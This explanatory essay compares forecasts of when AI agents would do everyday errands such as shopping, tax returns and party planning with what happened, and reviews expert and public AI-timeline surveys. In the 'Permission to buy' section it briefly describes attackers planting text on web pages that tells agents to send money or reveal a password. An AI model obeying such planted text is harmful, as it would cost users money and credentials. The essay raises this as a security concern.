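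The interview apparently took place early in 2026, so he was grading a forecast for 2026 when the year had barely begun. That spring, Zhang and colleagues found that the best of eight models completed only a third of everyday online tasks such as placing orders. If the USB stick stands for any purchase from any shop, the forecast's error is 0 at best. If one completed purchase is enough, the error is +1, because of the Southwest booking in 2025. Either would be a very good result for a forecast made five years ahead, though people are more likely to look back at stories that came true than at ones that didn't.

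Technology executives gave earlier dates. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, claimed that agents would soon start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

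Newport writes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of it happened. He describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The critic Gary Marcus told him that language models would never deliver what the companies had promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry had only been too early and that "Decade of the Agent" would be a better name than the year of the agent.

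Newport is too hard on Altman, who said only that agents "may" join the workforce and was arguably right about programming. In its review of *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project cites annualised revenue of over $500 million for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by September 2025. But Newport's verdict seems fair for Weil's examples. Agents could complete a booking that year, but there is little sign that many people used them for bookings.

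Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, was more accurate about personal assistants. In it, companies advertise assistants in mid-2025 that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and that ask the user to confirm purchases. The assistants "struggle to get widespread usage". AI Futures Project later graded this as correct, noting that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent in July with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. The forecast was easier than the one from 2021 because it looked only a few months ahead and Operator was already on sale. Still, *AI 2027* anticipated that a company could release a working assistant that few people wanted.

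By contrast, the venture capital firm Radical Ventures predicted at the end of 2024 that web agents would go mainstream in 2025 and become the next "killer application" in consumer AI. A year later, Radical Ventures (2025) marked the prediction wrong. Operator, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet had all come out, but none had seen serious mainstream adoption. The firm's main explanation was that the products worked well in demonstrations but not reliably enough, or on enough sites, for everyday use. It suggested that web agents might break through in 2026.

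### How much people use them

Neither review includes a count of users. Radical Ventures instead asked its readers how many people they knew who regularly used Claude for Chrome, which is reasonable to ask but doesn't measure overall usage.

Sales figures are a better test. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from "agentic checkout", meaning purchases completed by an AI agent. It also predicted that spending on advertising aimed at AI agents would reach $5 billion. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks the forecast as a miss because it could not establish either number. The closest figure it gives is about $1 billion in annual transactions, which the founder of a company called Instinct reported.

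Americans spend more than $1 trillion a year in online shops, so even if all of Instinct's transactions were American purchases by agents, they would be less than 0.1% of that spending. Other companies' agents also buy things, and the share of purchases made by agents could be well above average at a retailer popular with early adopters. But that retailer's share would have to be more than 50 times 0.1% to reach the forecast.

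The 5% forecast was wrong in an area where the report had usually done well. In an analysis of its forecasts from 2018 to 2024, the State of AI Report (2026) scored 75% on adoption, products and company behaviour, compared with 59% overall, counting partly correct forecasts as half. Its misses more often had the wrong date than the wrong direction. The 5% forecast may also come true late, but it did not come true within the one year the report gave it.

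People took up chatbots much faster than AI that spends their money. In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said he had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026 and that the real number was already in the billions. The second figure may be too high, but his forecast was clearly not too optimistic.

### "Go do my taxes"

In May 2025 two researchers at Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, discussed tax returns with Patel on his podcast. According to Patel's later summary, they forecast that by the end of 2026 a user would be able to tell an AI system to do their taxes. The system would go through the user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask the user about the doubtful ones and file the return.

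The researchers were more cautious than that in the interview. Douglas said AI would "absolutely" be able to handle receipts for company expense reports reliably by the end of 2026. He said whether it could do a whole tax return would depend on someone caring enough to train a model to interpret the tax code correctly. He expected the model to make mistakes, but suggested that Patel would too if he had to do everyone's returns.

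Douglas also said in advance that if AI became much better at software engineering while computer use stayed poor, the reason might be that companies had put all their effort into software, though he didn't expect this. These conditions make the forecast hard to refute. If no AI system can do a tax return on 31 December, the task may have been too difficult, or nobody may have tried hard enough to train for it.

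In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that June, Patel bet against the end of 2026 and gave 2028 as his 50% year for his own business's taxes. He set the standard at what a competent general manager could do in a week. He had three reasons:

- AI models learn computer use partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts. If a task takes two hours, the model has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. In that time, it could have made 60 attempts at a two-minute task. Processing images of the screen also takes more computing power than processing text.
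- Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that was already on the internet. There is no comparable collection of recordings of people using computers.
- Ideas that look simple afterwards take a long time to get working. By Patel's count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, although the basic idea was just to train a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

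He compared AI's ability to use computers in 2025 to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was interesting but not very useful. He compared the ability to complete a tax return to GPT-4, which came four years after GPT-2. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but not an agent that could handle a week-long project.

Patel acknowledged possible answers to his point about data. Text might already teach a model a lot about how software works, and a model that writes good code could build its own practice websites. The first answer looks stronger now because agents do much of their work through code and files instead of the screen. His argument about slow feedback is also somewhat weaker, since the best reported full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0's long tasks roughly doubled between June and September 2026, though some of that rise came from changes to the test. Both arguments still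 apply to receipts that Patel can reach only by logging in to a supplier's website and clicking through it.

Kokotajlo, whose timelines are much shorter than most people's, replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed about the tax return. He expected AI to outperform the best human programmers in early 2028 and thought this roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. They disagreed mainly about when AI would learn on the job as people do.

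### What AI can do with a tax return now

*TaxCalcBench* (2025) divides tax filing into collecting the documents, entering the information into tax software and calculating the completed return. It tests only the calculation. The paper concluded in July 2025 that language models still needed conventional tax software to calculate returns reliably.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a newer benchmark from Columbia University, is closer to the task in the forecast. It has 55 invented taxpayers with returns for 2025, and an accountant reviewed every case. The agent receives some of the facts, a collection of official guidance and an empty return. It has to get the missing facts from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the exact question asked. An agent that doesn't notice a gap will leave something out or make something up. Patel had asked in the interview whether a model would recognise when it needed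 to check something with him, and Douglas had said it would by the end of 2026.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got every key field right in 64.0% of returns. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate on individual fields (91.9%) and got the final outcome right in the most returns (81.8%). The stronger models' mistakes were concentrated in a few areas. Opus 5.5 made errors on the deduction for medical and dental costs at 5.2 times its average rate. That is fairly encouraging for Douglas, since errors in one known area are easier to train away or pass to an accountant than errors spread over the whole return.

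Corporate tax shows a similar pattern. In September, Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), with a score of 77.64%. Models did better on numbers and calculations, where the best score was 87.97%, than on forms and filings, where none scored above 74%.

None of these tests involves searching a real inbox, persuading a supplier to send an invoice or filing a return with the tax office. The OSWorld 2.0 task in which an agent assembles an expense claim covers some of the searching, but agents still fail most tasks of that length. DAPLab compared models only with each other, so we can't say how 64.0% compares with Patel's competent manager. The whole errand would succeed 64.0% of the time only if the agent collected every document without a mistake. If it managed that for 80% of taxpayers, and its success at collecting documents was independent of its success at preparing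 the return, about 51% of returns would be right from start to finish.

People do use AI to help with their taxes, but in two cases described in Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, a person was still responsible for them. One man checked an AI-made spreadsheet before sending it to his accountant. A consultant, Zhiyao Pei, asked three chatbots how a California business tax applied to him, got different answers, and paid the largest amount any of them suggested.

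People may be becoming less willing to trust AI in place of a tax professional. The Tax Adviser's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026) describes a survey in which 37% of respondents would consider doing so, down from 43% in 2025. The survey was conducted for an invoicing company and measured what people would consider, not what they did.

Patel's version of the end-of-2026 forecast now looks likely to be wrong. This will be hard to confirm because most Americans file their tax returns between January and April. If an agent reached the required standard in December, few people would have a return to try it on until the new year.

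### A party and a wedding

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026, published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, are easier to score because they include probabilities. She gave about 80% for the child's birthday party and about 20% for the wedding, which involves finding a venue within budget, negotiating with caterers and photographers, maintaining a seating plan and scheduling the toasts.

In August, Cotra reviewed both forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable's assessment was that AI had probably already organised such a party without anyone documenting it. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment that it probably hadn't. She thought every component was there, but she wasn't seeing anyone use AI this way. She marked the party as unclear, because an agent might manage it if someone spent more effort and money than a child's party is worth.

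In January she had said to imagine a budget similar to what a person would charge for the same work. So if an agent could organise the party for less than a party planner's fee, the forecast should count as correct, even if most parents would never pay that much. Setup time is a separate problem, because a parent who spends a weekend configuring an agent to send invitations has not been saved much work.

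She found the wedding forecast much easier to judge. She thought AI was "very clearly far from" organising a wedding, and was confident she would have heard if it had organised one, because people would pay for that. She expected agents' lack of reliability and judgment to be a serious problem in a project of that size.

Under the logarithmic score used earlier, each forecast scores +0.47 if the outcome it rated more likely happens and −0.92 if it doesn't. Cotra's total is +0.94 if AI does the party but not the wedding, and −0.45 if it does neither. Her score on these two errands therefore depends mostly on whether AI does the party, which is undocumented.

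Cotra thought AI's progress in logistics was roughly on track with her forecasts, while its progress in mathematics was well ahead. In logistics, nobody could point to a birthday party that AI had organised. In mathematics, she had given about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several AI systems earned perfect scores there in July. Across all her categories, AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

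### Why errands trail test scores

Longer errands give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the errand. It would finish 74% of 30-step errands (0.99³⁰) but 4% of 318-step errands. Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 30 actions for a task in the first OSWorld, and the average for OSWorld 2.0 is 318.

Agents can do much better if they notice and repair their mistakes. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *r* is the share of errors the agent repairs, and *n* is the number of steps, then

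chance of finishing = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

| Errors repaired | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 97% |

If an agent with a 1% error rate learns to repair nine out of ten errors, it gains as much as it would by cutting that rate to 0.1%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take and the risk of making things worse. In the interview with Patel, Bricken said that models begin to back up and try another approach when they train on harder tasks, but that in 2025 this did not yet carry over very well to other kinds of work. The OSWorld 2.0 results suggest that agents still do this too rarely.

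An agent can't repair every mistake. If it clicks the wrong date, it can go back, but if it buys a nonrefundable ticket for that date, the money is gone. Suppose five of the 318 steps are irreversible and the agent repairs 90% of its errors on the rest. Its chance of finishing falls only from 73% to about 70%, but a failure can be far more expensive. Tests usually score a wrong purchase the same as an abandoned search.

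Agents were also much worse at using computers than at writing software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons, at a 50% success rate, on nine benchmarks. Horizons for software and reasoning were generally 50 to 200 minutes or more. Those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. METR described computer use as about two years behind, which is consistent with this gap if horizons double every four months, since a 50-fold increase would then take about 23 months (4 × log₂ 50).

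The estimate for computer use is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on METR's software tasks. It also reports that OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. That suggests poor tools caused some of the gap, although agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's structure as text.

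The later results on OSWorld 2.0 allow a rough check. If every task is treated as 1.6 hours long and METR's assumed slope holds, the best full-completion rates imply horizons of about 20 minutes in June 2026 and 65 minutes in September. A horizon of two minutes in March 2025 that doubled every four months would have reached 27 minutes by June 2026 and 45 by September. The two sets of figures are close for such a crude method, though the 65-minute estimate includes Anthropic's corrections to the test.

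The same trend helps explain why the two tax forecasts differ. It reaches two-hour tasks, about the length of work in Patel's example of slow training, around the start of March 2027. It reaches tasks that take a 40-hour week, the length he gave for his business's taxes, in August 2028. If Douglas and Bricken had a simple return in mind, their date was only a few months ahead of the trend. Patel's 2028 date fits the longer job he described. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, the trend would not reach the 40-hour task until about 2031.

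But these dates are for an agent that succeeds only half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a ten-minute booking about 82% of the time on METR's curve, or about 89% if the chance of failure per minute is constant. To get 99% reliability, a user would have to give it tasks that take a person less than a minute. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that demanding more reliability shortens the horizon a lot. This is one reason a system that can do an hour of programming in a test still may not be trusted with a short errand.

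A personal assistant also needs to know the person it is helping. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its horizons are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do than to what someone familiar with the work could. A new hire could find a flight that leaves before noon, but wouldn't know that the traveller's mother hates changing planes in Frankfurt unless somebody told them. Explaining this takes some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

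### Permission to buy

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can fail because some websites use anti-bot systems that block it. Retrying may not help, since a site that blocks an agent once may block it every time. The assumption that steps fail independently therefore doesn't hold. An agent might succeed on 90% of attempts overall and still be unable to order groceries for someone whose only local supermarket blocks it.

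An agent that misreads one page in a thousand will usually do so where the mistake is harmless. But an attacker who plants text telling agents to send money or reveal a password will choose a page where obeying does harm, and can copy whatever works to other pages. A low average error rate is therefore a poor measure of how safe an agent is with a saved credit card.

Companies can limit the damage by making the agent ask before it buys anything, as Google's optional setting does, but this only helps if the user reads the order carefully. For a USB stick, checking the model, price and delivery address may take nearly as long as buying it. Confirmation makes more sense for a holiday, where the agent might save hours of searching and the user would want to check the dates anyway.

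This caution can also lower test scores. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model stopped at the final confirmation, but many customers would prefer an agent that stops there to one that buys the wrong thing.

Part of the solution may have to come from banks and legislators. The State of AI Report predicts that in 2027 Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, and that an American state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. The liability rule would leave customers with less to lose from a bad purchase.

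## Do experts expect AI sooner than the public, and who has been more accurate?

In recent surveys, AI experts usually expect faster progress than the public does. In older polls, the public expected human-level AI decades before researchers did. The questions changed a lot between the older and recent surveys, which probably explains the reversal more than any change in opinion does. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions in a 2022 tournament, although both groups underestimated progress. There is very little evidence about how accurate the public's AI forecasts are.

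### The same questions put to three groups

The most detailed comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run about once a month since June 2025. Its members are AI experts, superforecasters and ordinary Americans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. They also forecast the longest time horizon at that success rate by the end of 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The first two rows of the table give the median forecasts, and the last two show how fast the horizon would have to grow to match them.

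| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% year for eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time until the end of 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Implied doubling time after that | Nearly 3 years | 15 months | Over 7 years |

The last two rows assume steady growth between each pair of dates and take the middle of each 50% year:

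doubling time = time elapsed / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The three groups nearly agree about 2026, so the seven-year gap between experts and the public comes almost entirely from what they expect afterwards. Taken literally, the public's median answers mean that the horizon doubles in eight months and then takes more than seven years to double again. Perhaps no single person believes this, because whoever gave the median answer to one question may have been far from the median on the other. But the pattern suggests that many people answered the two questions without checking one against the other.

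All three groups may have underestimated progress. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026. However, these are software tasks, and METR put computer use about two years behind software.

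At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part that spring, counting only those who had also answered the first survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in August and September 2025. If the groups were of similar size in 2026, the superforecasters' date of 2028 comes from only about 60 people.

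The public also expected slower progress than experts did on most of LEAP's earlier questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys. The public predicted less progress in 71% of them and more in 21%, with no significant difference in the rest. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

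The groups overlap a lot, however. The researchers measured this with Cliff's δ, which takes every possible pair of one expert and one member of the public:

δ = share of pairs in which the expert expects more − share in which the member of the public does

Across the forecasts, δ was 0.16. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, so being an expert only weakly predicts a person's forecast.

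Which group expects the most progress also depends on the question. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, the public 12% and superforecasters 8%. Superforecasters expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, experts 25% and the public 15%. For 2027, however, the public expected a larger share than the experts did, 2.5% compared with 1.6%. As with the time horizons, the public's forecasts were close to or above the experts' for the near future and below them for later dates.

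None of LEAP's published questions is about when AI will shop or use websites for people. Its recent surveys have covered robotics, the economy, security, AI research and timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the survey that closed on 10 June and says the next will be about benefits.

The closest match is a question about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slowest, AI can match a competent human assistant on simple, well-defined tasks that take a person less than an hour, "like drafting emails or planning vacations". Anyone who thought even this was too optimistic had no slower scenario to choose. The panel's designers apparently assumed that AI would be able to do such tasks by then, and they didn't ask when it would be able to make payments, such as for a holiday.

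### Polls in which the public expected AI first

The cleanest older comparison is Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). In early 2017 Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of the news site The Conversation when a computer would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

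| Chance that it has happened | AI researchers | Robotics researchers | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |

The readers' 50% year was 22 years earlier than the AI researchers'. Walsh also gave everyone a list of 70 occupations. On average, the readers said AI or robots could take over about 37 of them within two decades, and the researchers said about 30.

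*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) used a much better sample of the public, 2,000 American adults surveyed by the polling company YouGov in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe asked them about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, including asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The researchers AI Impacts had surveyed two years earlier gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2061. HLMI is a stricter standard, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of three decades.

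The Sentience Institute surveyed a total of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. The median forecast in 2023 was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, and one in five respondents thought some AI systems were already sentient (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). This is weaker evidence about whether the public expects AI before experts do, because no experts answered the same question and a machine could be very capable without being sentient.

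None of these polls asked the public when AI would be able to browse the web, fill in a form or buy something online. The closest match is Zhang and Dafoe's definition, which mentions a travel agent's work, but only as one example of the tasks a machine would have to do, so the 54% is not a forecast about booking travel.

### Why the result changed

Researchers' timelines became shorter, but the HLMI date of 2042 from AI Impacts' 2024 survey is still later than the 2039 given by Walsh's readers. It is much later than 2028, by which Zhang and Dafoe's respondents already thought the chance was better than even. The change in experts' forecasts could therefore narrow the gap but not reverse it. A reversal would also require the public's forecasts to have moved later.

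There is little sign that the public's expectations of AI have changed much. The Sentience Institute's respondents were still giving very short timelines in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. LEAP has repeated a question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the public's average among people who answered both times rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while experts went from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The public moved the least, and towards expecting more from AI. LEAP's comparison doesn't cover 2018 to 2025, when a bigger change could have happened.

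Question wording is a better explanation. The older polls asked about human-level AI without giving any starting information. LEAP mostly asks about measurable quantities and gives the current figure and some background with each question. For example, participants read that driverless cars accounted for about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips at the time. People who know little about the subject will probably stay fairly close to such a number and so forecast slow change.

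Without such a number, many people answer "fifty-fifty", often meaning "no idea" rather than even odds. Zhang and Dafoe offered ranges of probability with 40–60% in the middle, and the median answer for 2028, the first date they asked about, was 54%. The answer might have been much the same if the first date had been 2048. Respondents paid some attention to the date, since they gave higher chances for later years, but the 54% is poor evidence that the typical American in 2018 had a view about 2028 in particular.

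The public's answers about AI can be extremely sensitive to how a question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. When the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events, their estimates were nearly a million times lower. Estimated dates presumably shift less than tiny probabilities do, but a shift of ten or twenty years would not be surprising.

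LEAP provides a partial test because the same people answered questions about specific measures and about AI in general. Its scenario question has a "rapid progress" option, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields by the end of 2030, and this is the part of LEAP most like the old polls. The public gave this option an average of 26%, compared with 23% for experts and 14% for superforecasters. So the public's expectations were relatively high for AI in general, even though the same sample expected slow progress on most specific measures.

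This test is flawed because Murphy and colleagues treat the answers as the chance of each scenario, when the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of progress. Someone certain that rapid progress would not happen could still answer 20% for that scenario if they expected a fifth of the panel to disagree. The three-point gap between experts and the public is also tiny compared with the 22-year gap in Walsh's survey.

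Different samples could also explain part of the change. Walsh's readers had chosen to answer a survey about AI and robots, and such people may expect more from the technology than most. The YouGov respondents had not selected themselves in this way. LEAP's public consists largely of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted weeks, plus extra recruits from underrepresented groups. The researchers weighted the answers to match the American population by age, sex, race, income, education and party, but this doesn't correct for how much the participants enjoy forecasting studies. Participants spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as a typical opinion poll takes.

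To see whether effort or skill mattered, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress. The worse forecasters tended to expect more progress on specific applications such as driverless cars and drugs, while the better ones tended to expect more investment in AI. These correlations were weak, at most 0.27. The results make it less likely that LEAP's public expects slow progress because its members are unusually skilled, though the comparison included only people who take part in forecasting studies.

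The choice of experts seems to matter less. Walsh asked AI and robotics researchers, while LEAP also includes economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes. But of 408 comparisons between two types of LEAP expert, only 7.8% showed a significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which short AI timelines are common, made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who responded. Weighting their answers down to 14% did not meaningfully change the results.

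The wording therefore probably explains most of the reversal, though the samples and researchers' shorter timelines probably contributed. A pollster could settle much of this cheaply by asking half of a representative sample Zhang and Dafoe's question and the other half a LEAP-style question that includes the current figure.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks to humanity and some nearer-term events. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could earn money for accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had a known answer, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those questions.

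Four of the results concerned progress in AI. Three were scores on language-model tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to each outcome that occurred.

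| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected less than AI achieved, and the experts came closer every time. Under the logarithmic score used earlier, the difference between two forecasters depends only on the ratio of their probabilities:

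difference = ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂)

The difference averages 1.04 in the experts' favour, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 2.8 times the probability that superforecasters did. But the four questions weren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved.

The experts' advantage also disappears across all 38 questions in the tournament, on which superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts also predicted a lower cost for green hydrogen than the superforecasters did, and the actual cost was higher than either group predicted.

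A possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect a lot from their own technology, which would have made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on carbon capture, where it was slow. If so, their better AI forecasts don't show that they understood AI progress better than superforecasters did. But the carbon capture experts were different people, and two fields are too few to establish a pattern.

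Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat a simple program that continued the existing trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly, which such a program predicts well. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over that of an individual.

In the tournament's longer-term forecasts, AI experts again expected AI sooner than superforecasters did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports medians of 2046 for AI experts and 2060 for superforecasters. The question was about a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a determined questioner, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn an old video game. Only nine AI experts answered it, compared with more than 30 superforecasters.

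By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks sooner than experts did. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts had. One would hope to see this from forecasters who noticed they had been too cautious, but the panels and questions are different, so some of the change may have other causes.

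Skilled forecasters also did badly on AI outside the tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe comparisons that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt made between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters from the prediction site Hypermind underestimated benchmark scores the most, while the Metaculus community was among the best calibrated. In August 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was about 50%.

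### A famous finding that was a mistake

Writers on AI timelines often repeat that experts' predictions are no different from anyone else's. The claim comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that they could not tell experts' dates from non-experts', and that people in general tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction.

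In 2016 AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used this column to separate experts from non-experts, but the people without that label included experts who had used a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, which they thought came from having several versions of the spreadsheet.

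When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation instead, it found that people working on artificial general intelligence tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. The observation about 15 to 25 years did not depend on the faulty column.

Even without the error, the study could not have shown who was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived. It could only compare the predicted dates with each other.

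### What is known about the public's accuracy

In the 2022 tournament, a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%. This score covers all the resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, so it doesn't separately measure how well the public predicted AI.

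Outside AI, the public does less badly. ForecastBench is a standing set of forecasting questions on many subjects, used mainly to compare AI forecasters with people. It uses the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the median answers of a public survey scored 0.145 and those of superforecasters 0.111, about the same as always giving the right answer a probability of 62% and 67%, respectively. The public had the advantage of more people per question, an average of 49 compared with eight superforecasters. The public's score also depended on how their answers were combined, since using the average instead of the median worsened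 it to 0.159.

Some of LEAP's forecasts can already be partly checked. In its first survey, the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Both groups had read that the best score at the time was 19%. By the end of 2025, it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The increase over those first few months was 70% of what the public expected over more than five years, and 39% of what experts expected.

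AI has improved a great deal at mathematics since then. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which is not part of LEAP's question. A system that can do that should have little trouble with the three easier tiers, so the public's 50% is almost certainly too low. The experts' 75% is probably too low as well, but this is less certain because LEAP's question uses the April 2025 version of the benchmark, and Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. If most of those errors cause right answers to be marked wrong, even a perfect system might not reach 75%.

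Experts have also guessed low on newer questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The institute says this now looks like a substantial underestimate.

On tests of AI progress, the public's forecasts appear to have been less accurate than experts', at least on FrontierMath and probably on time horizons. Both measure technical work, and few people outside the field had heard of them before the survey. Nobody has scored the public's forecasts on subjects it might know better, such as whether people would let AI do their shopping. Its forecasts of slower progress could well be more accurate there, given how few people used the web agents of 2025.

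The older polls will be easier to judge in 2028. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave human-level AI a 54% chance of existing by then, and the Sentience Institute's five years also end that year. If such machines exist by then, the public's 2018 forecast will have been far closer than the researchers' 2016 forecast. It would still be hard to know how many of those members of the public expected it and how many picked the middle answer because they had no idea.

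## How much of the disagreement comes from the questions and the people asked?

The questions account for much of the gap between published dates. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automation by 2047 or by 2116, depending on whether the survey asked about tasks or occupations. Asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the expected wait for the same event. Who is asked usually matters less, though in some surveys it has moved dates by decades. People who answer the same question also differ by decades, and better wording wouldn't remove that disagreement.

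### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks survey respondents about human-level AI in two ways. It asks some when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, will be feasible. It asks others about the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

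In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' dates for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are more than 60 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at the same time or soon afterwards.

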